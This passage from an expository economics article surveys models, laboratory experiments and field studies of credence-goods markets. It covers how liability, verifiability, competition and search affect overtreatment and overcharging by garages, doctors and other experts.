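Price competition lowers the markup. Once two garages agree, the driver knows that the diagnosis is right and compares only their prices, so each garage gains by slightly undercutting the other. These price cuts eliminate the reward for examining the car. More second opinions could make up for a lower markup, but drivers seek them only if they suspect that some mechanics are guessing, because a second opinion would be a waste of money if every mechanic examined the car.

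Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found this tension between price competition and effort in their full model. The market does worse than it could, even given that nobody can observe effort, and a price control that limits competition raises welfare. In the example, a minimum markup of 40 costs drivers more, but the extra money goes to garages, so the higher price is not itself a waste. Welfare rises because mechanics examine the cars and drivers need fewer second diagnoses. A 1998 version of the same work covers several kinds of contract, and under some of them competition leaves no gains from trade.

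Welfare here includes the experts' profits, so customers do not necessarily share in the gain. The result also assumes a market in which experts do not exaggerate problems. If repairs differed in cost and drivers could verify them, a regulator who raised prices would have to keep the markups on different repairs similar. Otherwise, experts would diagnose carefully and then lie about what they found.

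### Paying for mistakes

In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm looked for a contract that would achieve what competition cannot. They return to minor and major treatments, and assume that the customer can see which one he got. Only he knows whether it worked, so payment has to depend on what he reports. The contract sets three payments: one for an immediate major treatment, one for a minor treatment that the customer reports as a success, and one for a minor treatment that he reports as a failure, which also covers the major treatment the expert then provides.

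Suppose that a proper diagnosis costs the garage 5 and that all three payments are 45. A garage that diagnoses each car spends 5 on the diagnosis and 40 on the average repair, so it breaks even. Trying the minor repair on every car, and the major one when that failed, would cost 20 + 30 = 50 on average. Doing the major repair on every car would cost 60. The garage chooses to diagnose because it pays for its own mistakes, and the driver has no reason to lie about the outcome because he pays 45 in any case. If a diagnosis cost 15, the garage would try the minor repair first, which would then also be the cheapest course for the garage and driver together.

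Bester and Dahm proved that if delay costs nothing, some contract of this type always achieves the best outcome, even when diagnoses are sometimes wrong. If delay is costly, there may be no such contract. Suppose that waiting for a second repair costs the driver 20 and that a proper look costs the garage 18. Looking is still worthwhile, because the total cost is 58, compared with 60 for trying the minor repair first. But the garage ignores the cost of the driver's wait unless it is paid less when a repair fails. To make it look, the contract would have to pay it at least 12 less when the driver reports a failure, and a driver whose car runs perfectly would then falsely report one. This conflict arises when diagnosis is moderately expensive and neither problem is much more likely than the other. When diagnosis is very cheap or very expensive, some contract still achieves the best outcome.

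Having one firm diagnose and another repair solves the problem for any cost of delay. If the driver reports a failure, the mechanic who diagnosed the car is paid little and the one who repaired it is paid a lot, so the driver saves nothing by lying. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky had found that their market remained inefficient even when diagnosis and treatment were separate. In their model the experts compete with one another, whereas Bester and Dahm use a second expert to divide the work. A doctor and a pharmacist can divide work this way, but it is impractical for a gearbox repair.

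The contract also restores the commitment that second opinions remove, because the customer is not allowed to hear the diagnosis and then leave without paying. Bester and Dahm cite a similar proposal for Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, to pay one price for an operation and all related care over the next 90 days, including any return to the hospital. Britain, Germany and Maryland have similar programs.

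### Shopping for price and fit

The driver in Wolinsky's model sees every price before he sets out. In *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), customers learn an expert's price and recommendation only by visiting. Some customers visit every expert for free, and the rest pay for each visit after the first. Experts cannot announce in advance that they treat only minor problems, which rules out Wolinsky's specialists. Customers can verify which treatment they received, so cheating takes the form of overtreatment.

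If another visit costs very little, all experts are honest. Their prices vary, but they expect the same profit from either treatment, as under equal markups. At higher search costs, there is an equilibrium in which experts overtreat some minor problems. In that equilibrium, lower search costs mainly hurt the cheats when cheating is common, but hurt honest experts more when it is less common. Honest work then becomes less profitable, so more experts cheat and prices rise.

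The level at which the effect reverses depends on the number of experts and the cost of the major treatment. In one numerical example, there are two experts, a cure for a minor problem is worth 1, and a major treatment costs 3. Experts overtreat 46 percent of minor problems when another visit costs 1.2, and the model's formula gives 62 percent when the visit costs 1.0. Increasing the number of experts from two to five lowers the overtreatment rate from 46 to 35 percent in this example, but raises it from 12 to 72 percent in another where the major treatment costs 0.1. These figures are calculated rather than observed, but they give reason to doubt that easier comparison always makes experts more honest.

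In the model, a low price from an expert who recommends the major treatment suggests that the expert is honest. A dishonest expert is unlikely to win over customers who compare every expert, so he charges more to those who don't.

Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, adopt Wolinsky's conditions of liability without verifiability and first hold prices fixed. If all garages are alike and charge the same two prices, they cannot all be honest at any positive search cost, because no customer would then pay for a second opinion and a garage could lie without being caught. Liu and Moriya then assume that customers also care about fit, such as a doctor's manner or a handyman's availability. A driver who trusts every garage may still visit a second because he dislikes the first, and so learn that the first one lied.

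Let $a$ be the chance that a driver likes a garage well enough to stop searching. An honest garage can sell to him whether or not he has been elsewhere. A cheat can sell to him only if he has not been elsewhere and likes the garage well enough to stop searching, because anyone who has heard an honest diagnosis will refuse. Honesty pays if the markup from overcharging, divided by the honest markup on a minor repair, is at most $1/a$. At prices of 36 and 60, the honest markup is 16 and the markup from overcharging is 40, so garages can all be honest if $a$ is no more than 40 percent. Easier search makes drivers pickier and honesty easier to sustain. The argument assumes that drivers care more about the price difference than about any difference in fit.

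Even when searching costs drivers almost nothing, it may not keep garages honest if there are only a few of them. If two garages always recommend the major repair, each gets half the drivers and earns an average of 20 per minor problem in the market. A garage that told the truth instead would win all the drivers but earn only 16 per minor problem. With three garages, the average from cheating falls to 13.3, so honesty pays better.

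This mechanism works only if drivers are dissatisfied often enough to keep looking. An online platform that removes unsuitable garages from its list gives drivers a better fit, but under common assumptions about how fit varies, it also makes them more likely to stop at the first garage, which can then lie with less risk. Price competition also weakens honesty, because it reduces the profit on an honest minor repair. Experts can still be honest under price competition if there are many of them, searching takes little time or money, and very good matches are rare. Liu and Moriya therefore expect encouraging drivers to shop around to work better when combined with price regulation.

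## What experiments and field studies found

In these models, an expert's honesty depends on which conditions hold. Economists can seldom change one condition at a time in real garages, but they can easily do so in a laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues turned the 2006 model into a computer game that 936 students played for money. In this first large experiment on credence goods, only half of the model's main prediction held.

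### Sixteen versions of one market

Half of the students played sellers and half played customers for 16 rounds. In each round, a seller posted one price for the minor treatment and another for the major one, in whole points from 1 to 11. The customer saw the prices and decided whether to buy. If the customer bought, the seller learned which of the two equally likely problems the customer had, then chose which treatment to provide and which to charge for. The treatments cost the seller 2 and 6 points, the same ratio as the garage's 20 and 60. A cure was worth 10 points to the customer, and diagnosis was free. A customer and a seller who did not trade received 1.6 points each. Four points were worth one euro.

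The sixteen versions combined four conditions in every possible way:

- Under liability, the software did not let sellers undertreat.
- Under verifiability, it billed customers for the treatment they actually received.
- With reputation, customers could recognize sellers they had met before, but could not see how those sellers had treated others.
- With competition, customers chose among four sellers instead of facing one whom the computer picked at random.

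Without liability or verifiability, customers expect the minor treatment every time and will pay at most 3 points. The seller's profit would then be 1 point, less than the 1.6 she gets for not trading, so the market should collapse. Liability should restore trade at an effective price of 8, and verifiability should restore it at equal-markup prices of 6 and 10. Reputation should change nothing, because everyone knows which round is the last. A seller has no reason to be honest in that round, so she has none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Competition should shift the gains from sellers to customers. It should also revive trade without liability or verifiability, because a seller who can serve several customers can earn more than 1.6 points in total with a profit of 1 point on each, but she would still undertreat them.

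The next table shows the results without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved. The undertreatment rate covers customers who needed the major treatment, and the other two rates cover those who needed the minor one.

| | Neither safeguard | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted efficiency | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
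| Measured efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Trade | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |

Liability worked almost as well as the model predicted, while verifiability had no significant effect on trade or efficiency. Liability succeeded partly because the experiment's software prevented undertreatment, the source of most of the waste, whereas a law can only threaten to punish sellers for it. But customers also traded far more often under liability, even though sellers still overcharged three quarters of the customers they could. The overcharging cost customers little because the two prices were usually only a point or two apart.

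Without liability, customers averaged about 1 point a round and would have done better by never trading. They learned this slowly. After a successful treatment, 57 percent bought again in the next round, compared with 32 percent after undertreatment. Even with no safeguards, though, 27 percent of sellers supplied the right treatment every time.

Efficiency in all sixteen versions was as follows:

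| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither safeguard** | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| **Liability** | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| **Verifiability** | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| **Both safeguards** | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Without safeguards, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but sellers undertreated as often as before. Customers may have become too trusting. Reputation might have done more if customers had learned how a seller had treated everyone else.

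Competition lowered prices by about two points and raised trade to between 73 and 99 percent, but it did not make sellers more honest overall. With competition and no safeguards, nearly three quarters of customers who needed the major treatment got the minor one. When sellers faced both competition and liability, prices fell so far that they would have earned more by staying out of the market.

### Why equal markups failed

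Verifiability is supposed to work by leading sellers to set equal markups on both treatments, but only about 4 percent of the price lists in the basic verifiability version did so. About 95 percent had a higher markup on the minor treatment, which rewarded undertreatment. The most common list, at 38 percent, charged 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. If the seller is honest, these prices split the gains evenly, so that buyer and seller each get 4 points from a minor treatment and 2 from a major one. The predicted list of 6 and 10 looks much less fair, because a customer with a major problem pays 10 for a cure worth 10 and gains nothing, while the seller earns 4.

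Even sellers who did post equal markups overtreated 40 percent of the customers with minor problems, though they gained nothing by it. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, explain this by how sellers feel about their customers' earnings. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 points from either treatment. A customer with a minor problem earns 6 if she treats him honestly, but only 2, the same as she does, if she overtreats him. A seller who dislikes earning less than her customer will therefore overtreat. One who wants the largest total gain will be honest, and a spiteful one will always supply the wrong treatment.

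The same mixture of feelings can explain why the market without safeguards did better than predicted. The model predicts the worst possible treatment in that market, so kindness can only improve the result. Under equal markups, where the model predicts perfect honesty, ill will can only make the result worse, and a seller loses no money by acting on it. Under liability alone, overtreating a customer costs the seller 4 extra points but doesn't change his bill if she was going to charge him the higher price anyway, so doing it out of spite wouldn't hurt him.

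To test this, Kerschbamer and colleagues ran new sessions with 128 participants, with prices set by the computer. The price of the major treatment was always 8, while the price of the minor one varied. When the minor treatment was priced at 4, the markups were equal, and sellers overtreated 33 percent of customers with minor problems in one version of the test and 53 percent in another. At 3, the major treatment earned sellers one point more than the minor one, and they overtreated 91 percent. At 5, the minor treatment earned one point more, and they undertreated about three quarters of customers with major problems. Of the 53 sellers whose behavior was consistent and complete enough to classify, fewer than a quarter acted as the standard model assumes. Most of the others cared about equality or about the total gain.

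This is good evidence about what sellers do when both treatments pay the same. It explains less of the lost efficiency in the 2011 experiment, because equal markups were rare there. Most of the loss came from undertreatment at price lists such as 6 and 8, where the seller's profit is enough to explain it. Kerschbamer and colleagues argue that the same feelings kept sellers from posting equal markups. The popularity of 6 and 8 fits this argument, but a test in which the computer sets the prices cannot show why sellers choose them.

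Students may also behave differently from people who repair cars for a living. Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2014), in *Car mechanics in the lab*, had 96 apprentice mechanics in their third or fourth year of training play the sellers. Liability raised efficiency from 11 to 62 percent, while verifiability raised it only to 13 percent. But the mechanics overtreated much more than the students had: 20 percent of the time without safeguards, 11 percent under liability and 25 percent under verifiability. Overtreating cost them money in the first two cases. Beck and colleagues suggest that the mechanics were following a habit from the workshop, where customers notice a repair that fails but not one that was unnecessary. Overtreatment declined over the rounds, which is consistent with unlearning a habit, although the mechanics may also have needed time to understand the game.

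### Cheating outside the laboratory

Early papers on credence goods relied on indirect evidence of fraud. Wolinsky cited an estimate by the US Department of Transportation that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Emons cited a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that an ordinary person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a doctor's relative. Both figures suggest overtreatment, but neither shows that anyone lied. The mechanics may have made mistakes, and doctors may be more reluctant to have surgery than other people.

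Later researchers sent undercover customers to experts. The best of these studies vary only what the expert believes about the customer, such as whether the customer is a tourist or has insurance. Honest mistakes should not depend on these beliefs, so a difference in how experts treat the groups points to fraud.

One study covered more than 300 taxi rides. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45 percent of the drivers took at least a short detour, which is overtreatment, and that 11 percent overcharged by adding false surcharges or manipulating the meter. The drivers apparently matched the fraud to what each passenger could not check. They took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and added surcharges for those who seemed not to know the tariff.

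In Austria, researchers took notebook computers to repair shops and told some of the shops that insurance would pay. Those shops charged about 80 percent more than the others. Most of the difference came from billing for more working time, though some shops also replaced parts unnecessarily. Working time is hard for any customer to verify, and insured customers have little reason to try.

Researchers sent a healthy patient to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (28 percent) proposed treatment. Some may have made an honest mistake, so this figure is an upper limit on fraud in the sample. But the dentists proposed treatment more often when the patient appeared to have lower social status, which honest error does not explain well.

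Car repair is the hardest case to interpret. Henry Schneider took a car with known defects on 91 undercover visits to garages. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) gives an undertreatment rate of about 75 percent for the same study. Schneider sometimes hinted that he might become a regular customer, which affected the diagnosis fee but not the quality of the work.

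Much of this undertreatment probably came from carelessness or lack of skill rather than fraud. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2020) points out that about 80 percent of the mechanics failed to find all three planted defects. A mechanic who overlooks a defect loses the chance to charge for fixing it, so greed is a less likely explanation. Even an unnecessary repair may come from a mechanic who cannot find the fault and replaces parts until the noise stops.

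In the student experiment, undertreatment was the main problem, whereas in medicine it seems to be overtreatment. Dulleck and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. First, doctors often cannot set their own prices, and the prices set for them may reward the major treatment. In American data, for example, the rate of Caesarean births responds to how much more doctors are paid for them than for natural births. Second, insured patients worry less about the cost. Third, doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis have a good reason to overtreat if they could be sued for doing too little.

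### When the expert can be wrong

This last reason falls outside the 2006 model, which assumes that every diagnosis is correct. In the 2023 version of *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues had 576 students trade in a market where experts could misdiagnose problems. Treatments were verifiable, with the minor one costing 20 and the major one 60. A cure was worth 150, and 40 percent of problems were major. An expert whose minor treatment failed paid the customer 50.

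Equal markups no longer keep experts honest once they make mistakes and pay for failures. Suppose a diagnosis that is right 70 percent of the time indicates a minor problem, leaving a 22 percent chance that the problem is major. The minor treatment is narrowly the better choice, because it saves 40 in costs and loses an average of 33 through failed cures. But at equal markups the expert does not benefit from the saving, and the minor treatment exposes her to an average penalty of 11, so if she is selfish, she supplies the major treatment to everyone. She would follow her diagnosis if the markup on the minor treatment were between 11 and 30 points higher than the markup on the major one.

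The students' choices mostly fit this reasoning. They followed a perfect diagnosis 77 percent of the time and an uncertain one 70 percent of the time. Compared with equal markups, a higher markup on the minor treatment made them about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the diagnosis, and a higher markup on the major treatment made them about 8 points less likely. In sessions where experts chose how accurate a diagnosis to pay for, those who had been more generous in a separate test bought more accuracy. Where accuracy was fixed, the more generous experts were no more likely than the others to follow the diagnosis. This is some evidence against explaining experts' behavior mainly by their feelings about customers.

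Insurance made experts less careful. They followed the diagnosis 72 percent of the time for insured customers and 76 percent for uninsured ones, and the share who paid for no diagnostic accuracy at all rose from 16 to 21 percent with insurance. Yet insurance raised efficiency overall, because 98 percent of insured customers traded, compared with just under 90 percent of the others. The gain would presumably be smaller for illnesses that people would see a doctor about even without insurance.

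*The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) studies experts of unequal skill. One type always diagnoses correctly, the other is sometimes wrong, and customers cannot tell them apart. The weaker type can be right to ignore the diagnosis. In the garage example, where a working car is worth 110, a mechanic who is right 70 percent of the time should follow his diagnosis only if between 20 and 57 percent of breakdowns are major. Above that range, he serves drivers best by replacing every gearbox, and it is not fraud if some of those gearboxes turn out to be undamaged.

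An efficient outcome is always possible in this model if an expert who earns the same either way does what is best for the customer. But there can also be equilibria in which skilled experts ignore their diagnoses and give everyone the major treatment, so better training is wasted. Liu and colleagues conclude that certificates that reveal an expert's skill can help and never reduce efficiency, and that small fines for failed treatments work if a court can verify the failure. Baumann and Rasch find that in markets with second opinions, experts who get better at recognizing minor problems may also recommend the major treatment fraudulently more often, which can cancel out the benefit.

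### Liability and verifiability in practice

The software in the 2011 experiment enforced liability perfectly, but a real garage can replace only the gasket of a broken radiator, which may then hold for a few days before it leaks again. A warranty has to last long enough to cover the second leak. But the longer it lasts, the more damage caused by the driver it also covers, and the less reason he has to look after the car. The garage will then refuse to pay for some failures, and a court has to decide whose fault they were.

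In medicine, the patient may be the only person who knows whether the treatment worked. Dulleck and colleagues ask how anyone could prove in court that a pain is still there. A patient who could collect compensation just by reporting pain would be tempted to lie, and a doctor who expected such claims would overtreat or turn away difficult cases.

Verifiability looks easier to arrange, but it hardly helped in the 2011 experiment, even though every customer knew exactly which treatment he had received. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, writing with Sutter, conceded afterwards that asking for the replaced part cannot be an effective remedy. A driver who cannot even recognize the part is in a worse position than those customers.

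Customers also have to accept equal markups, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubted that many would accept a fuse priced to earn as much as an engine. In the experiments, though, sellers usually took a higher markup on the minor treatment than on the major one, and many customers accepted it. But these treatments cost sellers 2 and 6 points, so equal markups produced ordinary-looking prices such as 6 and 10. Customers would find an engine-sized markup on a fuse much harder to accept.
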